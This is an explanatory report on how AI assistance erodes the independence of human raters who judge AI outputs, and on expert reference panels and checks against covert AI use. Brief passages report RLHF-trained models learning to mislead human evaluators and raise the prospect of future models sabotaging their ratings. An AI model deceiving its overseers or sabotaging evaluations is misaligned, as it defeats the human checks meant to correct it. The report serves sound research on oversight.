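# Monitoring and preserving independent human judgment in AI oversight

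## How AI assistance changes the people who judge AI outputs

In practice, human oversight of AI means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced or proposes to do and decides whether it is acceptable. A rater is anyone who scores, compares, checks or approves AI outputs, whether their job title is annotator, labeler or reviewer. Developers use raters' verdicts to train and evaluate language models. Companies that run AI agents (systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps) ask people to approve the riskier steps. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight and calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

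Raters increasingly use AI to help them judge AI outputs. An answer may run to several pages or contain code that takes an hour to check, and a second model can often find the weak spots faster than a person can. But the rater's verdict is supposed to be a check on AI, and it becomes less useful the more it repeats an AI's assessment. Working with AI every day may also change raters in ways that last beyond any single evaluation.

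### How a judgment reaches a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgment to shape a model's behaviour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early, detailed account of the method. A model wrote summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labelers compared two summaries of the same post and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how sure they were. The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which summary a person would prefer, and trained the summarizing model to maximize the reward model's score. Labelers compared the new summaries, and the researchers trained a new reward model on all the labels collected so far and repeated the cycle.

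Most comparisons in that project went to only one labeler each, so a labeler's lapse usually entered the training data with no second label to contradict it. Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. The reward model then spreads their habits far beyond the comparisons they judged, because it scores outputs that no person reads.

Verdicts are also used to evaluate systems. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, turns their votes into a widely cited leaderboard. Verdicts authorize actions too, as when an agent stops to ask its user for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. These uses overlap because a developer can log approvals and later train on them.

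AI can help at any of these points. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critic models to point out problems in model-written code to the human contractors reviewing it. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In other setups, the AI gathers evidence, proposes a verdict for the rater to confirm, or judges the items it is confident about and leaves the rest to people.

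### Three kinds of change, and why they need different remedies

The most immediate change is that raters follow the AI on the item they are judging. One reason is automation bias. Another is anchoring, in which a person who sees a proposed answer before forming a view tends to settle near it. Asking raters to record their own verdict first should reduce anchoring, because anchoring depends on the order of events. Automation bias can remain, because a rater may still abandon a correct first verdict after learning that the AI disagrees.

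In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this kind of following on a task close to ordinary rating work. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual workers on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, workers were right on 71.3% and the checker on 60.5%. The researchers then showed separate groups of workers different parts of the checker's output and compared the groups' results on these hard sentences.

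When the checker was wrong, unassisted workers still reached the right answer 61.5% of the time. Workers who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse. Those who saw only its verdict also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence scored 64.0%, no worse than unassisted workers. When the checker was right, the same evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

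In a second kind of change, the rater sees the same qualities in an output as before but moves the line between acceptable and unacceptable. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, who coined the term "criteria drift" for the way users' standards change as they interact with model outputs.

The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters could pick one of the two answers, call a tie, or vote that both were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of unchanged models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the study's model, a voter rejects both answers when the perceived quality of the better one falls below the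 voter's threshold.

New voters cannot explain all of this, because individual voter identifiers also grew harsher, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 that were active for at least a month. (An identifier follows a network address, so it is not always one person.) Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. They had become harder to satisfy but, by this measure, no worse at telling a better answer from a weaker one. A higher r would produce this pattern, and so would closer reading, which turns up more flaws and lowers q₁ and q₂. These two explanations cannot be distinguished from the votes alone.

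Inconsistent ratings can look like a change in standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, mixed in with AI-generated ideas. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Individual scores varied so much that a researcher's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently counted as a real change in judgment. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that the researchers' judgments were noisy than that their standards shifted in one direction.

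The third kind of change is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with automation for a while. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less fit the operator is to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same applies to people who oversee AI agents. Studies of doctors performing colonoscopies have looked for such a loss after AI assistance, but there are no comparable studies of raters. Jain and colleagues found that accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between their first and third waves. This is weak evidence about deskilling, because the workers spent only an hour or a few hours per session on a task that was new to many of them, and the comparison is between waves of a shared pool rather than between the same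 person's earlier and later scores.

Taking the AI away is the simplest way to tell these changes apart. A rater who was merely following the AI recovers at once. A rater whose standard has shifted stays too strict or too lenient but can still rank outputs correctly, much as the Arena voters could. A rater who has lost skill also gets the ranking wrong. The first rater needs a change in what they see and when, the second needs recalibration against fixed examples, and the third needs to resume practice without AI. Hiding the AI's verdict will not restore a lost skill, and extra practice does little for a capable rater who copies the AI because the quota leaves no time to think.

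### Why accuracy and agreement can improve as independence is lost

Suppose an AI and a human rater working alone each judge 1,000 items as "accurate" or "inaccurate". The AI is right on 90% of the items, the rater is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The AI gets 100 items wrong, and the rater marks 80 of those verdicts as wrong. The rater's error-catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the rater marks as wrong, is therefore 80%.

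If the rater now copies the AI on a random half of the items and judges the other half as before, accuracy becomes half of 90% plus half of 80%, or 85%. The error-catch rate falls to 40%, because the rater catches no errors on the copied half.

More generally, if the rater copies a share c of the items, the AI's accuracy is a and the rater's own accuracy is h, then the rater's overall accuracy is ca + (1 − c)h and the error-catch rate is (1 − c)h. When the AI is more accurate than the rater, copying more items raises overall accuracy and lowers the error-catch rate. A rater who copied everything would reach 90% accuracy, the best score available, and catch no errors.

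The whole improvement comes from items that the AI already had right. The unaided rater wrongly rejects 180 of those 900 verdicts and the half-copying rater only 90, which more than offsets the 40 extra AI errors that the half-copying rater misses. But those 900 verdicts were correct without a rater. The rater's contribution is catching the AI's errors, and the half-copying rater catches only half as many as the unaided rater.

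Inter-rater agreement, how often raters give the same verdict, misleads in the same direction. Two unaided raters whose errors are independent agree on 68% of items. If each copies the AI on half the items, chosen separately, they agree on 79%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, rises too. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it goes from 0.36 to 0.58 if half the items are truly accurate and raters err equally often in both directions. A manager would probably attribute the increase to better training or clearer instructions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, make the same point about real annotation, where showing several people the same AI suggestions raises their measured reliability.

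Even a second review of every disagreement between rater and AI may not reveal that the rater is copying the AI. The unaided rater produces a queue of 260 disagreements, of which 80 are real AI errors. The rater who copies the AI half the time produces a queue of 130, of which 40 are real errors. Real errors make up 31% of the queue in both cases, and the shorter queue may look like an improvement.

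Human and AI errors are seldom independent. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, unassisted workers did better on hard sentences that the AI had right (71.3%) than on those it had wrong (61.5%), so people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. A rater's error-catch rate can therefore be lower than their overall accuracy even if they never copy the AI. Over-reliance means following the AI where it is wrong and the rater alone would have been right, so measuring it requires knowing how people judge the same items unassisted.

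### The feedback loop

A decline in raters' scrutiny matters most when their verdicts are used for training. Suppose the raters who check a coding assistant's work have grown less careful. They begin to approve code that looks tidy and comes with a confident explanation, including some that does not work. A reward model trained on those approvals gives more weight to tidiness and confidence, and a little less to correctness. Training the assistant against this reward model moves it toward tidy code with confident explanations. The next batch contains more errors of the kind these raters already miss and fewer obvious ones to keep them alert, so their scrutiny weakens further.

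Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop of this kind for AI agents. The loop requires only that training optimizes for approval and that approval no longer reliably indicates correctness, so it could occur even if no developer wants inattentive raters.

Independent raters' errors are scattered and partly cancel out in training, but errors copied from one AI consistently fall on the same kinds of item, so a reward model can learn them as if they were a preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that any systematic shift in the preference signal can reach the trained model this way, whatever its origin. If a model replaces the human judge altogether, a bias could pass directly from model to model.

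Researchers have measured some parts of the loop. The experiment by Jain and colleagues tested how AI help affects single judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how training changes the outputs raters face, by comparing how often people misjudged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, and they approved more wrong outputs as correct. The outputs had become more persuasive without becoming reliably more correct. The paper attributes this to flaws in the reward, since models trained on a better reward misled people far less often.

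Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) present evidence in *RLHS* that better-informed judgment leads to a better model. They showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the AI's advice, such as how a purchase might turn out, before asking for feedback. The resulting models were substantially better aligned than those from ordinary RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a bias in preference data becomes a bias in the reward and then in the model's behaviour.

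Two links in the loop remain inferences. One is that months of AI assistance make working raters less careful or less able. The other is that repeated exposure to more persuasive outputs further weakens their scrutiny, beyond making each item harder to judge. No published study appears to have traced the whole loop. The Arena result suggests the opposite, since those voters became harsher as models improved. But they were volunteers who wrote their own prompts, and the log does not record whether any of them had AI help, so the result cannot settle how AI assistance affects paid raters.

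No published study appears to have followed working preference raters through a period of AI assistance, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data. The closest thing to a direct check is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Most batches of work included comparisons between two fixed sources of summaries, and the researchers tracked how often labelers preferred one source to the other. The rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise", but the passage gives no figures and the paper describes no AI assistance for the labelers. Developers may have longer records for raters who now work with AI, but outsiders can rarely examine them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline and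 reports that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

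## Expert panels that judge without AI

If all the raters in a pool drift in the same direction, they still agree with one another, so a developer needs to compare them with something outside the pool. A reference panel is a group of experts who judge without AI and whose verdicts are the standard for other raters. Experts are expensive and slow, so the panel judges only a small sample of the main pool's items.

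Many of the panel's verdicts become the correct answers for gold items, which managers place unannounced among a rater's ordinary work. The panel also settles disputes, such as when two raters disagree about whether an agent should have deleted a file. Every few months, it can judge a fresh sample that the main pool has also judged, so the developer can see whether the gap between the two has grown. Settling a dispute usually requires reading both raters' arguments, so the resulting verdict can't also serve as a clean benchmark for that item.

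### Who sits on the panel and what they see

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using experts wherever possible, and at least highly trained crowd workers. Credentials are imperfect evidence that someone will judge well, because a person can know a subject and still miss errors in fluent text about it. A trial on items with objective answers, such as code that either runs correctly or doesn't, gives better evidence.

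The trial's results should be broken down by type of error. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people working blind judged whether pairs of database entries described the same thing. They recognised every true match but only 82.7% of the non-matches, for an overall accuracy of 91.3%. A panel with these error rates would accept about one in six non-matches as matches, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

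Panel members should not see the AI's verdict, its reasoning or one another's votes. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. AI summaries can also influence members, and this is easier to overlook. If a summary leaves out the sentence that contains the error, the member approves the summary instead of the output. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes a simple version of these rules. Its two annotators never saw each other's labels or the AI's, and they worked from the same prompt as the AI judge, so people and AI answered the same question.

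*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who grade long answers against a complex rubric with no support produce highly variable scores, because they read the rubric differently and overlook relevant details. It names the well-paid assessors whom the US standards agency NIST hires for its text-retrieval evaluations as one of the few exceptions. It proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and that a language model then search the answers for them. A panel working without AI can adopt the first half of this proposal. Its members would list the required information before reading any output, so that they make several narrow judgments instead of one vague one, and then search the answers themselves.

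Each member should record a verdict and a reason before any discussion. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one person noticed, but it can also let a senior or confident member sway the others. If the developer keeps the original votes, it can still measure how much members agreed independently, even when it uses the verdict reached after discussion as the final answer.

The rule for combining votes also affects the result. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), at least two people independently labelled each of 300 answers, and a third person settled disagreements where needed. If members are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the third needs to judge only 32% of yes-or-no items. Final accuracy is 90%, the same as if all three had judged every item, as long as the third also votes blind. *Tiny Moves* used a stricter rule and counted an error only when both annotators flagged it. Two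 members who each independently catch 80% of errors would jointly confirm only 64%. This rule suits a developer who wants few false accusations against a rater, but it will understate how often an AI is wrong.

Members also leave, tire, or begin to rely on AI in their other work. Replacing them one at a time keeps the panel's standard from changing abruptly. Before a newcomer's votes count, they can judge a batch of old items blind, alongside the sitting members. Choosing newcomers only because they agree with the panel would be a mistake, since they would probably share its blind spots.

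### How many items the panel must judge

The number of items the panel must judge depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If a rater agrees with the panel on 80 of 100 randomly chosen items, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Estimating the error-catch rate, the share of the AI's mistakes that the rater catches, takes far more work because only items the AI got wrong count toward it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a developer needs about 600 random items to collect 60 mistakes, which still leaves a margin of about 10 points. A panel of five, with each member spending ten minutes per item, would need a combined 500 hours to judge all 600.

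A panel finds mistakes faster if it reviews only items on which several AI models disagree, but it then misses the mistakes that all the models make. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. The panel therefore also has to review some items on which all the models agree.

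Evaluators can also save expert time by having an AI judge score a large sample and using the panel's verdicts to estimate and correct the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near one half. The saving is limited when the newest models are being evaluated. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

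### Majority voting and shared errors

If five panel members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all five are right (0.8⁵, or 32.8%), that exactly four are right (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%), and that exactly three are right (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%). The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as voters are added.

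Real panel members tend to make mistakes on the same items. Suppose that all members give the same verdict on 30% of items, that this shared verdict is still right 80% of the time, and that members err independently on the rest.

| Panel size | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, same verdict on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 90% |
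| 9 | 98% | 93% |
| No limit | 100% | 94% |

With shared errors at this level, a panel of any size can do no better than five independent members. A formula from survey statistics gives a panel's effective votes, the number of independent votes it is equivalent to. If n members' errors have an average correlation r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means members always err together, the panel has n / (1 + (n − 1)r) effective votes. In the example r is 0.3, so five members have 2.3 effective votes and no panel can have more than 3.3.

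Voting can also make a shared blind spot worse. If each expert catches a certain kind of plausible error 30% of the time, a majority of five catches it only 16% of the time.

Kohli measured this in nine AI judges from seven developers. Despite their different origins, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the difference. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judge configurations labelling shopping data were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although that panel did outperform each of its members.

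For people, Kohli estimates that ten votes carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This is probably too high, because the correct answer in that study was the majority verdict of 100 people, and the ten votes came from the same pool. A mistake that most people make would therefore count as correct. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, majority voting among an average of 5.5 workers per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to only 80.6%, while five independent workers of that ability would have reached about 90%.

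Panel members who don't use AI for the panel's work may still use it at other times. If the same assistant has led several of them to believe that an unsafe coding practice is fine, they bring that belief to the panel. Suppose five members decide by majority vote and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 94% of the time. If two members always vote alike because they use the same assistant, that falls to 90%, no better than three independent members. If three always vote alike, they decide every item, and the panel is right only 80% of the time, the same as one member alone.

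Having panel members use different AI assistants may help less than it seems to. In Kohli's data, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each paired models from different developers. The study measured only models, so how far their errors pass to users is unknown. A developer can check its own panel by measuring how correlated members' errors are on items with objective answers, and can try to keep some members who rarely use AI.

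### When the AI is more accurate than the panel

The strongest objection to a reference panel is that unaided experts may be worse judges than the AI. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI outperformed both individual workers and their majority vote. Calderon and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for human experts.

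In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90% of items and the person on 80%. A developer who always sided with the person would be wrong in about seven disputes out of ten. If the person's answers were used to grade raters, a perfect rater would score only 80%, and retraining raters to match those answers would make good raters worse.

A five-member panel whose majority is right 94% of the time is right in 64% of its disagreements with the same AI. But if the members share errors as in the table, the majority is right on only 90% of items and in about half of those disagreements. So the case for using a panel on factual questions depends heavily on how independent its members are.

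It also depends on giving them enough time. The workers in the first wave of the experiment by Jain and colleagues spent about two and a half minutes on each sentence, and the researchers had screened them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. The AI scored higher than the workers against an answer key that also came from people, whom the paper describes only as "high quality human raters". The result is good evidence that the AI beats hurried crowd workers but weak evidence that it beats careful experts. Extra time does little, however, when nobody has the information that would settle the question, such as the outcome of an experiment that experts are asked to predict.

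Panel members can also use tools that are not AI, such as compilers, test suites, databases and original documents. Running a program is usually better than guessing what it does. But the workers in that experiment could research claims online, and they still did worse than the AI. Tools also cover only what someone thinks to check, so code can pass every test and still contain a security hole that nobody wrote a test for.

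A panel that is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Jain and colleagues had unassisted people judge the sentences on which the AI was least confident and kept the AI's verdict on the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. The method works only when the AI tends to be less confident where it is wrong, because people never review its confident mistakes. It also works less well when people's errors overlap with the AI's, as they partly did in this experiment.

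Jain and colleagues also argue that future models might sabotage the ratings they give, and that people have much more experience guarding against dishonest humans than against dishonest AI. On this view, a developer may reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate panel in exchange for a check that doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. The argument is weaker if training has already taught the model which errors people miss, since the panel probably misses many of those errors too.

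Questions of value, such as whether a reply is condescending or a risk is worth taking, depend on what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on these questions. A model might learn to predict people's answers very well, but checking its predictions would still require asking people.

Expertise does not settle these questions, though. A cardiologist understands drug interactions but has no special authority on how much risk a patient should accept. There may also be no single answer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of its datasets of preferences between AI outputs, chance-corrected agreement among people was below 0.2. When there is no single answer, the panel should report how its members split. Many verdicts also mix values with facts. Whether medical advice is helpful depends partly on whether it is true,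 and the AI may know that better than the panel does.

None of these replies works for tasks that no unaided expert can judge, such as a software change that spans thousands of files or a proof too long for anyone to read. The panel would need years, and it doesn't help that members make different errors if they are all guessing. Persuasive outputs can make them do worse than chance. If each of five members is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and its verdict will look like a consensus.

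Panel members need to be able to answer "cannot judge", and the developer should count those answers instead of forcing a vote. If the share of these answers rises from one benchmark to the next, the panel can judge less of what the AI does. Experts can sometimes judge parts of work they cannot judge as a whole, but they may miss errors in how the parts fit together. For some tasks, the developer can wait to see what happens, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program fails. For the rest, it has to accept AI-assisted judgment, with no unaided human judgment to check it against.

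### Statistical tests for replacing human annotators

A developer may wonder whether it still needs the panel once its AI judge closely matches the panel's judgments. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to answer a version of this question. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining people on each item, counting ties for both.

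Let ρ_AI be the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the excluded person, and ρ_human the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. The AI beats that person if ρ_AI is greater than ρ_human − ε by a statistically significant amount after correcting for multiple tests. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of AI judgments. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2, an AI with a ρ_AI of 75% can win against an expert with 85%, given enough items, even though it matched the rest of the panel less well. The models in the study passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05.

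The test assumes that no answer key exists and uses the panel's collective verdict instead. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, the ideal AI under this test always predicts the majority vote. An AI loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong. The standard test therefore cannot show that an AI judges better than the panel, though Calderon and colleagues describe a separate version for tasks with known answers. The standard test also cannot reveal mistakes that the AI and the panel share, a limitation that Omar and colleagues say applies to every test based on human annotations.

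The test can also pass an AI that misses rare errors. In one dataset of news summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral that also gave mostly top scores passed on consistency, while other models did far worse. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that always gave the top score would pass too, and offer a correction that gives more weight to rarer labels. Anyone using the test for oversight should apply this correction, since most AI outputs are acceptable and the panel exists largely to catch the few that are not.

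The human annotators also vary widely. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used only three graduate students as its human reference. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators, but each rated only ten pairs, too few for a meaningful test against any one of them. An AI can pass by being slightly more careful than careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

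Omar and colleagues developed a successor that does not require everyone to judge the same items. For each item, the test randomly draws three human verdicts, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement changes. This is repeated many times with resampled items, and the AI passes if the researcher can be statistically confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the AI passed in 35% of pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations an AI answering at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

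One of their datasets contained pictures with an independent answer key, and an average person labelled them correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test can track accuracy well when people are good at the task. The simulations would work the same way with a human candidate in place of the AI, which suggests that a developer could also use the test to vet a new panel member.

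If a model passes the test, the developer can justify using it in place of one additional annotator from the same pool, on that kind of item. The developer still needs the panel, because testing the next model or the next kind of task will require new human verdicts.

Both tests also assume that the human verdicts came from people. If annotators consulted a chatbot, a similar AI will agree with them because the chatbot helped produce their labels, and that agreement will count in the AI's favour. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues recorded with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the AI raised agreement. They suggest that in these cases the AI is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. Several of their datasets are older than today's chatbots, which supports their interpretation, but a developer who recruits annotators now cannot so easily rule out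 that chatbot use raised the agreement.

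## Checking that unassisted judgments are really unassisted

A reference panel, a practice session without AI and the unassisted half of an audit all depend on people doing the work themselves. Suppose unaided raters catch 80% of an AI's errors, but a quarter of the people in the "unassisted" group secretly copy the AI on every item. The group's measured catch rate falls to 60%. If raters working openly with AI also catch 60%, the developer will conclude that assistance did no harm, when it actually lowered the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

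### How common covert AI use is

Almost all the figures on AI use come from crowd workers and survey participants, not from people who judge AI outputs. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. A classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the summaries to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was only 46 summaries, written around 1 June 2023. A month later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and again estimated AI use at about a third. Both estimates are dated because they reflect the chatbots of 2023. They also come from a task that suited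 those chatbots unusually well, and neither team had told workers to avoid AI.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. On the standard five-minute version, they flagged 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants as likely AI users. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate in a larger sample, using the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers that looked like the work of an AI or another outside source, even though the researchers had tried to deter this. In the paper's simulations, that much undetected cheating could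 shrink a measured effect by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

The lowest figure comes from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an April 2026 preprint that Prolific funded. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve suppliers and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk.

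The "under 1%" and "about 9%" figures could both be true of the same platform, because the Prolific-funded study looked for software that completes a whole survey by itself, not for people who read the questions and paste in ChatGPT's answers. The 16% may not represent modern AI. The lead author suspects old-fashioned scripted bots, because the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed people.

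The platform also matters a lot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which suggests that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were working together. Those participants all had approval rates above 98%, so a good record on the platform offered little protection. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research between 2018 and 2023 that traced low-quality Mechanical Turk data mostly to people, so the marketplace had serious problems before chatbots arrived.

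Estimates of AI use also depend on the detection method and the period covered. In a second experiment in July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated AI use in the same group of unrestricted Prolific workers at 27.6% using the classifier, 15.8% using the workers' own reports, and 10.9% using a strict set of behavioral rules. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which about a third of participants said they had used AI at some point to help answer open-ended questions, but the rate in any single study could be much lower.

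None of these studies measured expert panels or raters who only click a label. Panel members may have less reason to use AI, because the developer knows them, they usually earn more than survey participants and they have a position to lose. Clicking a label takes less effort than writing 100 words, so raters gain less by delegating it. But a hard item can take an hour to check properly, and raters who use AI all day may find it hard to stop. In the July 2023 experiment, people who often used ChatGPT were about 19 percentage points more likely to use AI on the task. Professional status doesn't guarantee unassisted work either. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about AI use by crowd workers, and nine admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, although nobody had asked them not to.

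### Instructions and self-reports

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI and explain that the panel exists to find the AI's mistakes, which copied verdicts would hide. The evidence suggests that this helps a little. In the July 2023 experiment, which divided 720 workers among nine conditions, a direct request lowered estimated AI use from 27.6% to 24.0%. Combining a request with an obstacle, such as showing the abstract as an image or disabling paste, lowered it to about 16%. Asking workers to summarize "in your own words" without mentioning AI had no clear effect. Xu and Malkin told one group of Prolific participants that they needed the opinions of real people and asked them to agree to work without AI. They flagged nobody in that group of 50, compared with four in the standard group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

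The instruction has to define assistance, because people can receive it without meaning to. A rater who searches for a claim online may see an AI-written answer above the results. Others may use a chatbot only to translate an item or correct their grammar. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this partial help from handing over the whole task. It also warns that too much emphasis on AI can make participants suspicious and change how they behave.

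Asking people afterwards whether they used AI catches only some of those who did. In the July 2023 experiment, 11 of the 31 workers identified by the strict behavioral rules admitted using it. All five Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged denied it. The question works better on browser agents, which can operate a web page on a user's behalf, although a user could instruct one to lie. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt the survey 270 times. Google's Gemini agent refused to take it every time, and the other two disclosed AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

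It is unclear whether money or moral appeals would make people more honest. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is due to test pay, bonuses, technical barriers and moral appeals by the end of 2026.

### Records of typing and pasting

A web page can record when someone types, pastes or switches to another window. If a 600-character answer arrives with 40 keystrokes, the person cannot have typed it on the page. The 928-person study flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far too little for the length of their answer, and researchers then manually compared each flagged answer with its keystrokes. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged those who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, which catches people who send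 a chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the text.

These rules miss anyone who reads an answer on a phone and retypes it. Xu and Malkin consider this unlikely, since retyping a long answer saves no time. But a rater who only has to click "acceptable" or "unacceptable" can copy a verdict from a phone with one click and leave no trace on the page.

Window switching is one of the few signs of outside help that remain when a rater only clicks, and it is a weak one. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged people who left the survey page at least as many times as it had open-ended questions. The rule's results matched those of their main method for 79.9% of participants. But the main method flagged only 46 of the 199 people in this analysis, so a rule that flagged nobody would have matched it for 76.9%. A rater may also leave the page for a good reason, such as checking a source.

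Speed is no more dependable as a sign of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their data cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference was not statistically significant.

A developer can use typing records to check labels by requiring a short typed reason for each verdict, as a well-run panel does anyway. This makes copying harder, because the person must also produce a plausible argument. It does not catch someone who takes the verdict from an AI and writes the reason unaided.

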